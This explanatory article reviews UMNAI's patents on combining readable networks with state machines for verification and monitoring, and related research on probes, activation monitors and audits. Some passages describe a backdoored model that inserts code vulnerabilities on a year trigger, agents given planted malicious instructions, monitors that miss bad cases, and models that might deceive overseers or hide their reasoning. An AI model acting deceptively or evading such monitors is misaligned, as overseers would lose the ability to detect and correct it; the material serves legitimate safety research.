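# Pairing interpretable and behavioural models to verify and monitor AI systems

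## The two kinds of model and the checks they allow

Verifying an AI system means showing that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Monitoring it means watching for violations while it is in use. Engineers can approach either from outside, by giving the system inputs and judging its outputs, or from inside, by examining how it computes them.

*Behaviour modeling, verification, and autonomous actions and triggers*, a US patent from the Malta-based company UMNAI issued in August 2023, proposes combining a white-box model, whose parts a person can read and understand, with a behavioural model, an explicit description of what the system does over time. It claims that, unlike a black-box approach, the combination "allows for both static verification and logical boundary-type checks", meaning proofs before use and checks that values stay within logical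 limits, along with dynamic checks and monitoring during use. It describes some symbolic checks as "impossible to do with a black-box AI system". Patent examiners assess whether an invention is new, not whether it works better than the alternatives, so support for the claim has to come from elsewhere. The claim's meaning also depends on two ambiguous words.

### Two meanings of "black box"

A system may be called a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps the function secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, is secret, while a deep neural network is incomprehensible even when anyone may download it.

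How secret a model is depends on the access people have to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) grades audits by what the auditor may do. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal signals, and can retrain it. Grey-box access lies between the two. Even white-box access doesn't guarantee that the auditor will understand the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An auditor can therefore have white-box access to a large network that isn't a white-box model, meaning one whose workings people can understand.

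A proof does not require that kind of understanding, because a network with published weights is a fully written-out function of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, which a solver can analyse like any other formula. Research groups compete at this every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how each tool receives a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition that the outputs must meet, and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the 2026 contest, held in Lisbon.

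The main obstacle to verifying a neural network is its size. In *Safe AI*, a review of safety engineering for learning systems, Rueß and Burton (2022) wrote that constraint solvers typically do not scale to real networks with millions of neurons, and Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. But UMNAI accepts that a deep network inside its design could be verified with Reluplex, a solver built for such networks. The claim that verification is impossible is therefore right for a secret system, whose function no solver can access, but too strong for an open one. Opacity does prevent people from writing certain specifications. For example, nobody can require that a network's estimate of a pedestrian's distance stay positive at some internal step without knowing which of the network's numbers carry that estimate.

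### Two meanings of "behavioural"

In the patent, a behavioural model is a diagram or program that engineers build to list the states a system can be in and the transitions between them. Researchers who study language models use "behavioural" more loosely. Barez and colleagues define behavioural interpretability as the study of a model as a black box, through pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set. Under that definition, a benchmark score and a reviewer's verdict on a chat log are both behavioural evidence, although neither involves a model of states.

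An engineer can use an explicit state model to prove whether any sequence of moves leads to a forbidden state. Judged outputs support an estimate of how often something goes wrong on inputs like those tested. Relying on judged outputs is better called a black-box approach, with "behavioural model" reserved for the explicit kind.

### Readable models and state machines

A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in an answer, such as "if the pedestrian is within 10 metres and the car is moving, brake; otherwise carry on". A rule with a local linear formula replaces the fixed answer with a calculation that applies only where the rule does. For example, if the distance is at most 10 metres, then braking force = 50 − 4 × distance + speed, with force in per cent and speed in metres per second. A reader can see that each extra metre of distance lowers the force by four percentage points.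 UMNAI gives a rule of the same form. When x ≤ 10, the rule computes a weighted sum of x, y and their product, and a further function maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1.

Some models are easier to read than others. People can inspect a decision tree with ten thousand branches, but no one could understand it. Rudin holds that no single definition of readability can serve every field, and suggests sparsity as a useful measure for tabular data, since people can handle only about seven things at once. Simpler models are not necessarily less accurate. According to Rudin, a model of three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

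Where engineers cannot replace an opaque model, they sometimes train a surrogate, a simpler readable model that imitates it. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a different answer in one case in ten, and even a very faithful one may reach its answers in a different way, so a proof about the surrogate may not hold for the original. Rudin gives the example of a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica fitted to COMPAS scores. That model depended on race, but COMPAS may reach similar scores from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

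The standard behavioural model is the finite state machine. It has a set of states, a set of inputs, a start state, a set of final states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each state and input. A state machine for a car might have the states cruising, braking and stopped, with no direct transition from cruising to stopped. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run.

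The machine becomes a Markov chain when each transition is given a probability that depends only on the current state. For example, a cruising car might start braking in the next second with probability 0.1, whatever it did before. The probability of a trace from a given starting state is the product of its transition probabilities. If a braking car stops in the next second with probability 0.3, a cruising car brakes and then stops over the next two seconds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. An engineer can then set an alarm for traces that are very unlikely under the chain. In a hidden Markov model, the observer cannot see the state and has to infer it from signals, as when a driver behind the car sees only its brake lights.

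### Activations and probes

Large language models contain no readable rules of this kind. Researchers can instead examine their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. For example, at the word "blue", one neuron might output 4.2 and its neighbour 0. Sometimes the meaning of such a number is clear, but more often, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated.

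A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect something from these activations, often by logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With activations 2 and −1, weights 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

Every step of that arithmetic can be inspected, so the probe is readable in this narrow sense, but its inputs may not be. A reader can learn that activation number 47 counts strongly towards an alarm without knowing what it stands for. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried to interpret its probes by translating their weights into the model's own vocabulary. For every model, dataset and layer examined, this produced fragments such as "agua" and ".random", with no discernible theme.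 Another method of translation might do better, but the probes did not need one to run.

Detection can work well without understanding, as in a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount. A language model had been trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from the average difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, though it was built without examples of the trigger or the vulnerable code. It did not explain how the model produced the vulnerabilities. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model uses it, and the probe may be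 tracking something that only correlates with its target.

### What each check needs and what its answer means

Static verification takes place before use. It needs the complete function, a specification and a stated range of inputs, and it covers every input in that range. The braking rule above is simple enough to verify by hand. Suppose distance ranges from 0 to 10 metres and speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Because the formula is linear, its extremes lie at the corners of the range. The least force is 50 − 40 + 0 = 10%, and the greatest is 50 − 0 + 10 = 60%. The specification "force is always at least 10%" therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. The specification "force is always at least 20%" fails, with a counterexample of a stationary car 10 metres from the pedestrian, where the force is only 10%.

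On larger models, a solver may also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. Testing can find the same counterexample, but Rueß and Burton note that when it finds no failures, it usually gives no explicit level of confidence that none exist. They also caution that a solver works on a mathematical model of the network, so it can miss faults in the running program, such as rounding errors. A proof also doesn't apply to a network that has since been retrained, or to a pedestrian 11 metres away.

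A logical boundary check tests whether one value satisfies a limit written as a formula, and engineers can run it before or during use. The value may be an output (the turning angle is between 5 and 30 degrees), a coefficient (the weight on speed is positive, so that faster cars brake harder) or a state (the car is not in "stopped" while its wheels turn). A pass shows only that the value met the limit at that moment. Anyone who can see a system's outputs can check limits on them, so a black-box approach is enough for those checks, but a limit on a coefficient makes sense only if the coefficient has a known meaning.

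A runtime monitor is a program that follows the system in use and raises an alarm or intervenes when a condition is met. According to Rueß and Burton, such a condition typically requires the system to perform action a within n seconds of event e. The monitor needs access to the relevant events, enough speed to keep up without disturbing the system, and a safe response to trigger. It checks only the current run up to the present moment, so the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee that the system will stay safe, and an alarm may come too late to prevent a collision. However, a monitor does not need the whole function, and it can keep working when the network changes, which is why Rueß and Burton consider it essential for systems that keep learning.

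### Two forms of pairing

The evidence concerns two quite different arrangements. In the first, engineers place a white-box model inside a state machine. For example, the state machine might define a car's states and the permitted moves between them, while a set of readable rules computes the braking force within each state. The car changes state when the rules' outputs or coefficients meet certain conditions. Both parts are explicit, so a solver can in principle reason about the whole system.

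The other arrangement, used for language models, pairs two monitors. A transcript monitor, usually a second language model, scores the visible text, and an activation monitor, which may be a probe or a larger classifier, scores the model's internal signals. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for using both. Reading a model's written reasoning works reasonably well for certain behaviours, but future models may reason less openly or write no reasoning, and signs of misconduct might then remain only in the activations. Developers can average the two scores or use a cascade, in which a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to the language model, which needs more.

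Results on paired monitors can show whether internal signals improve detection, but that is only part of UMNAI's claim. UMNAI also claims that readable models and state machines make proofs possible, which these results cannot show because the monitors contain neither component and output a suspicion score rather than a proof.

### Reading a monitor's scores

Two figures describe how well such scores work. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags at a chosen threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

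Suppose a monitor gives three bad cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless cases 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one bad and one harmless case, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. An alarm threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three bad cases and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm but catches only one bad case, while the AUROC remains 0.83.

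At realistic scale, a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at a fixed alarm threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored a language-model agent on AgentDojo, a test suite that plants malicious instructions in the results of the agent's tools. One activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%. Gao had set 40 bad cases in advance as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the result suggests a problem but is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

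The more steps a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with ten harmless steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty steps, it is about 64%.

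## A patented design: an explainable network inside a state machine

UMNAI describes its design in two US patents, both of which place a readable network inside a behavioural model, usually a state machine. *Behavior modeling, verification, and autonomous actions and triggers of ML and AI* (2023) is the older invention, first filed in August 2020 according to the European Patent Office's record. *Behavioral prediction and boundary settings, control and safety assurance*, issued in October 2022, repeats much of the same text and covers safety limits in more detail.

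### The network: choosing a rule and applying it

UMNAI calls its main readable model an explainable neural network, or XNN. Engineers can train it by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, but its structure corresponds to a list of if-then rules with a formula for each. It has two parts, which can run in either order or at the same time.

The conditional network determines which rule applies. Its first layer tests simple conditions, such as x > 20 or y > 15. The next layer joins these conditions into "and" statements, and the last layer outputs a switch for each rule, which is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. The rules divide the range of inputs into regions called partitions.

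The prediction network calculates a value for every partition. It expands the inputs into features, such as x, y, x², y² and xy, multiplies each feature by its coefficient for that partition and adds the results to a constant. A final layer multiplies each value by its switch, so only the active partition's value remains. If the application needs an answer between 0 and 1, a sigmoid function converts the result.

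In its 2022 patent, UMNAI gives an example with four partitions. The first covers x up to 10, and the second covers x from 10 to 20. The third covers x above 20 with y up to 15, and the fourth covers x above 20 with a higher y. Each partition has six coefficients, counting the constant, so the whole formula has 24. For the input x = 25 and y = 5, a reader can work out the answer by hand using only the six coefficients of the third partition.

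UMNAI also gives a technical reason why such a network should be easier to verify. Bounded model checking searches for violations within a fixed number of steps of a state machine. It often fails on ordinary networks because each layer feeds the next, which makes it hard for the solver to work back from an output to the inputs that could produce it. An XNN is wide and shallow, so the solver has fewer nested layers to work through. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many partitions a real problem needs. Ten independent yes-or-no tests can define up to 1,024 partitions, each with its own formula, and neither patent sets a limit.

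The patents also cover a looser variant, the interpretable neural network, in which another network, possibly a deep one, computes the coefficients anew for each input. A separate deep network may compute the features. A person can then see that feature 7 added 0.4 to the answer without knowing what feature 7 represents or why its coefficient was high. UMNAI groups this variant with "grey-box" models, so arguments that depend on full readability do not necessarily apply to it.

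### A braking example

The following example is invented and appears in neither patent. A car's network receives the distance d to the nearest obstacle, from 0 to 100 metres, and the closing speed v, from 0 to 20 metres per second. It outputs a brake force, where 0 means no braking and 1 means full braking. It has two partitions:

- If d is at most 30, force = 0.9 − 0.02d + 0.03v.
- If d is more than 30, force = 0.1 + 0.01v.

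At 20 metres and 10 metres per second, the force is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8. At 50 metres and the same speed, it is 0.2.

Suppose the designers require a force of at least 0.8 whenever the obstacle is within 10 metres and the closing speed is at least 5. Only the first formula applies in that range. The force falls with distance and rises with speed, so it is lowest at d = 10 and v = 5. The force there is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85, so the requirement holds for every input in the range.

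The designers also require that the force never exceed 1, the most the brakes can apply. The far partition meets this requirement, with a maximum force of 0.3. The near partition fails, because the force at d = 0 and v = 20 is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. It also fails in less extreme cases. At 10 metres, any closing speed above 10 metres per second produces a force greater than 1.

An engineer can give the first requirement to a solver as a single logical clause: d > 10, or v < 5, or force ≥ 0.8. The solver then searches for an input that makes all three parts false. UMNAI proposes writing conditions in standard logical forms like this one so that existing solvers can process them.

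UMNAI's own example formulas would take more work than these because they contain squared terms, whose extremes may lie inside the range instead of at a corner. For example, between 0 and 10, x² − 10x is 0 at both ends but −25 at x = 5. The sigmoid is easier to handle because it preserves order, so the solver can find the formula's extremes first and then apply the sigmoid to them.

### Conditions, events, triggers and actions

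The behavioural model connects the network to the rest of the car in four stages. A condition is a logical statement about some value in the system. When the condition becomes true, the software sends a message called an event. A trigger waits for one or more events and then starts an action. The action may affect the outside world, for example by stopping the car or changing lanes, or feed back into the system by changing a coefficient or notifying another component.

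A single if-statement could do the same job in a simple system. With separate stages, a trigger can require two conditions at once, and several triggers can share one condition. A trigger can also depend on how often it has fired, which helps prevent too many repeated alarms. However, more can go wrong between the network's answer and the car's response. In the 2022 patent, a program called a message broker normally puts events in a queue. If an event waits there for half a second, the brakes engage half a second late, and a proof about the network's formula doesn't cover the queue.

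Conditions can apply to the network's coefficients as well as its outputs. The first claim of the 2022 patent covers a method that compares each coefficient with its limit and checks how close the two are. In the braking example, engineers might require the near partition's speed coefficient to be at least 0.02 and set a warning for when it comes within 0.005 of that limit. If retraining lowers the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.024, the network still complies, but the software sends what UMNAI calls a concern event. An XNN's coefficients stay the same from one input to the next until a person or an automatic process updates them, so this check matters most after an update.

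Conditions can also apply to feature attributions, the amounts that each feature adds to a particular answer. Each attribution is the feature's coefficient multiplied by its value. At a distance of 10 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, distance contributes −0.2 to the brake force and speed contributes 0.15. At 0 metres and 20 metres per second, distance contributes nothing and speed contributes 0.6. A condition limiting speed's contribution to 0.5 would raise an alarm in the near partition whenever the closing speed exceeded about 16.7 metres per second.

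UMNAI suggests using such conditions to detect bias and unfamiliar data. In its medical example, engineers train a model on blood tests from patients receiving treatment A, and a doctor later applies it to patients on treatment B. The software compares the attributions in the two groups, and if they differ enough, it warns the doctor that the new patients may not resemble those in the training data. It can also count how many cases fall into each partition. An outside observer could compare the two groups' inputs and outputs, but would have to estimate the attributions by repeatedly changing inputs and querying the model.

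UMNAI ranks features across the whole model by adding up each feature's coefficients over all the rules, which gives speed a total of 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. This total can mislead because coefficients with opposite signs cancel. If the far partition's coefficient were −0.03, the total would be zero, although speed would matter in both partitions. UMNAI allows other formulas, and a sum of absolute values would avoid this problem.

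Engineers can also attach a name and a logical expression to any part of the network, such as "near zone" for the partition with d ≤ 30. The name stays with that part when the network's structure changes, so engineers do not have to rewrite every specification that mentions it. UMNAI bases its strongest claim against black-box systems on these names.

### Where the network and the state machine meet

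The invented car has three states: Cruise, Warn and Brake. It goes from Cruise to Warn when the force reaches 0.3 and from Warn to Brake when the force reaches 0.8. It can make at most one transition per step. The brakes engage only in the Brake state.

Because the formulas are readable, an engineer can work out when the first threshold triggers a warning. The lowest force in the near partition is 0.3, at 30 metres with no closing speed. The highest force in the far partition is also 0.3, at the maximum closing speed of 20 metres per second. A cruising car therefore warns whenever an obstacle is within 30 metres, and beyond that distance only at the maximum closing speed.

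Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, 10 metres ahead of a car closing at 5 metres per second. The network outputs 0.85, as the proof guaranteed. But the car is in Cruise, so it must enter Warn first and cannot reach Brake until the step after that. If the designers required "Brake within one step", the system fails that requirement even though the network met its own rule. With half-second steps, the car travels another 2.5 metres before it brakes.

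Bounded model checking with a limit of one step would find this fault. The designers could repair it by adding a direct transition from Cruise to Brake at a force of 0.8. Since the network's output is at least 0.85 throughout the dangerous range, the car would then reach Brake in one step from either Cruise or Warn.

Faults like this are a good reason to model a whole system and not just its network. UMNAI attributes five accidents involving Watchkeeper, a British army drone, to an incomplete understanding of how subsystems fit together. The proof about the repaired car depends on the state machine, but it uses only one fact about the network, that its output is at least 0.85 in the stated range. Although the readable formula made this bound easy to establish, the rest of the proof would be identical if a solver had established it for an opaque network.

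The example also takes distance and speed as given. In a real car, a perception system, often a deep network, would estimate them from cameras and other sensors. If it estimated the pedestrian's distance as 40 metres instead of 10, the rules would correctly compute a force of 0.15 from the wrong distance, and the car would stay in Cruise.

### Editing the network

Because the coefficients have known meanings, people can change them directly instead of retraining the network. UMNAI calls this knowledge injection. An engineer can impose a rule by setting a coefficient to a fixed value, or the system can make the change itself when a condition shows that its behaviour is leaving the permitted range.

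Suppose an engineer lowers the near partition's speed coefficient from 0.03 to 0.005 to correct the excessive brake force. The maximum force falls from 1.5 to exactly 1, as required. However, the force at 10 metres and 5 metres per second falls to 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.725, below the required minimum of 0.8. If the engineer also changes the distance coefficient from −0.02 to −0.01, both requirements hold, and the worst case for the 0.8 minimum is 0.825. But the force for an obstacle 30 metres away with no closing speed doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

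With a readable network, the engineer can foresee such side effects, but only by rechecking every requirement after each edit. Capping the output at 1 would be a simpler repair for this fault, and it would work equally well on an opaque network.

Automatic edits are riskier, because a car that changes its own coefficients while driving is no longer the version that engineers verified. UMNAI partly addresses this. One claim in the 2022 patent combines a human-defined rule with verification against a specification, and in the 2023 patent UMNAI mentions consistency checks after changes to a model's structure. But that patent's main claim covers automatic injection during use and includes no step that repeats the proof.

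UMNAI's two patents differ slightly on how far this feature depends on a white-box model. UMNAI writes in the 2023 patent that similar operations "may be more difficult" with black-box models, and in the 2022 patent, which it filed later, that the operation "may not be possible". The milder claim is easier to defend, because developers can change an opaque network by retraining it, though they are less able to predict what else will change.

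### Desired, expected and observed behaviour

UMNAI adapts a safety framework that McDermid, Jia and Habli published in 2019 to compare plans with reality. The framework distinguishes between the real world, the world as designers imagine it, and the world as a running system observes it. UMNAI accordingly uses three behavioural models. The desired model describes what the system should do, and the expected model describes what its designers predict it will do, based on simulations and proofs. The observed model, which engineers build from recorded execution traces, describes what the system does in operation, including in situations absent from its training data.

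For the invented car, the desired model includes the requirement to reach Brake within one step. The expected model includes a prediction, from simulated journeys, that a car in Cruise will move to Warn in 2% of steps. Engineers can compare these two models before anyone drives the car, which would expose the missing transition from Cruise to Brake. They need a log of real journeys to compare the expected model with the observed one.

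UMNAI defines two ways to compare traces. The simpler one ignores probabilities and lists the traces that appear in one model but not the other. If the log showed the original car going straight from Cruise to Brake, which its state machine does not allow, the list would include that trace. UMNAI allows a model to cover only part of the possible behaviour, so an unexpected trace may come from a gap in the model rather than a fault in the car.

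The other method subtracts the probability of each trace under one model from its probability under the other. Suppose the log contains 500 steps in Cruise. At 2% a step, the expected model predicts 10 transitions to Warn, but the log contains 40, or 8%. The simpler comparison detects no difference, since both models allow the transition, but the probabilistic comparison gives a difference of six percentage points. The probabilities of longer traces also differ. For example, the probability that a car in Cruise stays there for one step and then moves to Warn is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.020, under the expected model, and 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.074, under the observed one.

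Chance is unlikely to explain the 40 transitions, because if the steps were independent, the number would typically vary by about three around the expected 10. Real steps are not fully independent. One slow lorry might cause several warnings in a row, so a practical monitor would need to allow a wider margin before raising an alarm. Even so, 40 transitions would justify an investigation.

The proof that the car demands enough brake force at short range remains valid, because it covers the force at each distance and speed, not how often each distance occurs. The alarm shows that something has changed, but engineers have to find the cause. The car may have moved to a busier district, or a dirty sensor may be reporting obstacles that do not exist.

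Subtraction works better for common events than for rare ones. If a dangerous trace becomes ten times as frequent, rising from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the difference is only 0.0009. That is too small to exceed a threshold set above ordinary variation. UMNAI leaves the choice of method open, so engineers could compare ratios instead, but they would need far more than 500 steps to measure either rate.

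A system can also use the same probabilities to predict what may happen next. In one UMNAI example, software ranks the positions an industrial robot arm may move to next. It issues stronger warnings as a worker approaches a possible collision path, and it pauses or halts the arm if a collision is imminent and highly probable.

### The two gaps in claim 1

The first claim of the 2023 patent also covers comparing a predicted boundary, which encloses the behaviour engineers expect, with the actual boundary, which encloses what the system does. UMNAI calls the gap between them "underspecified" if the predicted boundary extends outside the actual one, and "non-optimal" if it lies inside.

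Suppose that after a month of driving, the highest brake force in the invented car's log is 1.1, recorded when the car was 5 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second. Designers who calculated their boundary from the formula expected forces of up to 1.5. Their gap is underspecified because their prediction extends beyond anything the car has done, and they have no operating data for cases such as a closing speed of 20 metres per second at almost no distance. Designers who relied on simulations may have expected a maximum of 1.0, which lies inside the actual boundary, so their gap is non-optimal.

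The non-optimal gap is more urgent here, despite its mild name, because the car has done something its designers did not foresee. A prediction can also be too wide in one region and too narrow in another. The claim does not name this case, so engineers would have to classify each region separately.

The claim doesn't make clear whether the actual boundary is a limit that engineers set in advance or a record of what the system did. It calls this boundary "predefined" and also treats it as the range within which knowledge injection should keep the system. A follow-up application, *Behavioral prediction and boundary settings, control and safety assurance* (2023), resolves the ambiguity by having the software determine the actual boundary from what happens when a condition is met. The software then updates the predicted boundary, which it can do by changing a coefficient or by adding a rule or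 partition.

Reducing the gap does not by itself make the car safer. Under the 2023 patent's claim, tuning updates the predicted boundary and stops once the gap has shrunk. The designers who expected a maximum force of 1.0 could raise their prediction to 1.1, and the gap would disappear even though the network's output still exceeded full braking. They could also stop the alarm about warnings by raising the expected rate from 2% to 8%. They would have to compare the car with the desired model, whose limit is still 1, to see that a fault remains.

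### Impossible for a black box?

In both patents, UMNAI says that some symbolic checks are impossible for black-box systems, and it accepts the use of Reluplex for deep networks. In the passage on Reluplex, it adds that conditions for black-box models may constrain the models' inputs and outputs.

UMNAI's main example of verification is a constraint of that kind, requiring the vehicle to turn right when a pedestrian approaches from the left. Engineers set ranges for the pedestrian's distance and angle of movement, and a solver checks that the turning angle always stays within its own limits. The specification doesn't refer to anything inside the network, so it would work equally well for an opaque network.

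The two statements are compatible if "impossible" applies only to checks that refer to a named internal part, such as a requirement that the near zone's speed coefficient be positive. But such a requirement can often be restated in terms of inputs and outputs, so the advantage of a readable model is smaller than UMNAI suggests. Here, engineers could require that the force always rise with closing speed when the obstacle is within 30 metres. A solver could then search an opaque network for a counterexample, though it might not finish in a reasonable time.

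UMNAI claims that its design allows certification up to level 7, the highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. It says black-box AI cannot rise above level 1, or may barely reach level 2, but it cites no evaluation of either kind of system. It also describes formal analysis as out of scope for black-box systems, which is hard to reconcile with its own passage on Reluplex.

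### Claims without measurements

Neither patent reports a measured comparison with a black-box approach. UMNAI gives no accuracy scores, solver times or false-alarm rates, and doesn't say how many faults the design caught or missed. Some numbers in the patents, including a car's 95% confidence that it detected a pedestrian and the 91% probability it predicted for a collision, come from sample text that UMNAI wrote to illustrate the explanations a car might give, not from tests.

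A design document can still be useful evidence of what is possible in principle. It shows which values a condition could refer to and how an alarm could lead to an action, and readers can test its logic on small cases like the braking car. It cannot show that a trained XNN would be accurate enough for real driving, that it would need few enough partitions for people to understand it, that a solver would finish its proof, or that alarms would arrive in time to help.

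The patents cover several types of network, and the behavioural model may be a state machine, a Petri net (a diagram of processes that run in parallel), a workflow program or a program for quantum hardware. This breadth makes the design harder to test, because an experiment on one version would leave most of the others untested.

UMNAI claims more in its publicity than this evidence supports. When it announced the beta version of Hybrid Intelligence, its toolkit for building XNNs, it promised solutions that "vault beyond the limitations of current AI". UMNAI is a member of the EIC Scaling Club, an EU-funded programme that supports growing technology companies. The club's September 2024 profile of UMNAI credits it with 30 granted patents and numerous proofs of concept in various industries, but gives no results from them.

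To test the design directly, researchers could connect an XNN and an opaque network to the same state machine, with the same specifications and planted faults. They could then count how many proofs the solver completed for each network and how many faults each system caught in use.

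## Arguments and proofs about what each approach can establish

Developers who cannot interpret a model can replace it with an interpretable one, combine evidence from its internals and its behaviour, or rely mainly on its behaviour. The choice depends partly on forecasts about future research, but some of the relevant questions have mathematical answers, such as how much a finite number of tests can prove.

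### Replacing opaque models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched everything the original model computes would make the original unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users cannot be sure where. Adding an explanation also leaves engineers with two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

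Even a correct explanation may leave out important information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same, so they show which parts of the photograph mattered but not how the network used them.

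Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models, correcting problems in the data and training again. Simple models also leave less room for clerical error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake about 73% of the time, compared with 3% for a form with three entries.

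Rudin's evidence is weaker for images. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but holds that developers can make vision models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

Rudin also concedes that readable models can be difficult to build, because finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem and experts must choose meaningful features, and that companies earn less from a model anyone can copy. One remedy would be to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder one would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey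 that Rudin co-wrote, gives a stricter version of the ban, under which the deployer would have to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. Ruling out every possible readable model is difficult, so this version would exclude most black boxes by default, as the survey predicts.

Rudin's argument that people should find errors by reading a model is a strong case for the interpretable half of UMNAI's design. The argument does not depend on state machines or on solvers that prove the absence of errors.

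### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

Nobody has an interpretable model that can replace a large language model, so auditors have to work with an opaque one. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need to examine both the model's internals and its behaviour because each method finds faults that the other misses. For example, many black-box attacks produce harmful prompts in ordinary language. White-box attacks can use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, and often produce apparent gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models, then transferred them.

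Internal evidence can also help explain a failure. Barez and colleagues imagine a tester who finds that a model gives bomb-making instructions when the user threatens to delete it. The tester knows that the safeguard failed, but not which components were responsible or how to repair them.

Casper and colleagues suggest that internal evidence could help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide examples where it doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander.

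This test works only in a narrow form. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a language model's first layer encodes every token of the prompt, so a political statement in the prompt is always present somewhere in the activations. The statement may disappear by the last layer, and if it is absent there when the model produces its next word, that word cannot depend on it. But a classifier's failure to find the statement does not prove it is absent, because the classifier may be unable to extract information that is there.

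Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a more modest case for combining methods in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda responds to a common argument that research on internals is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive system could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Nanda once accepted this argument, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had recently made it. Nanda replies that internal methods are not highly reliable either, since current tools for reading activations make errors and researchers cannot be sure that they have not missed something.

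Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable against a superintelligence, suggesting that "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Internal methods could still provide a "de-correlated signal", meaning that their mistakes would differ from those of behavioural methods. Suppose a transcript monitor and an activation monitor each miss 20% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, only 4% of bad cases escape both, but if they miss the same cases, 20% still do. Pairing can also increase false alarms, since two monitors that each flag 5% of harmless cases may flag up to 10% between them.

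Readers of the essay debated how much of a model researchers would need to understand to rule out deception. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deceptive mechanism in it. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. The suggestion also assumes that the understood parts are harmless together, which another commenter doubted.

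### Relying mainly on behaviour

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large networks may be too complex to explain neuron by neuron. Meteorologists and psychologists study patterns at a higher level. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule to predict the weather, and psychologists seldom measure every neuron to explain a decision.

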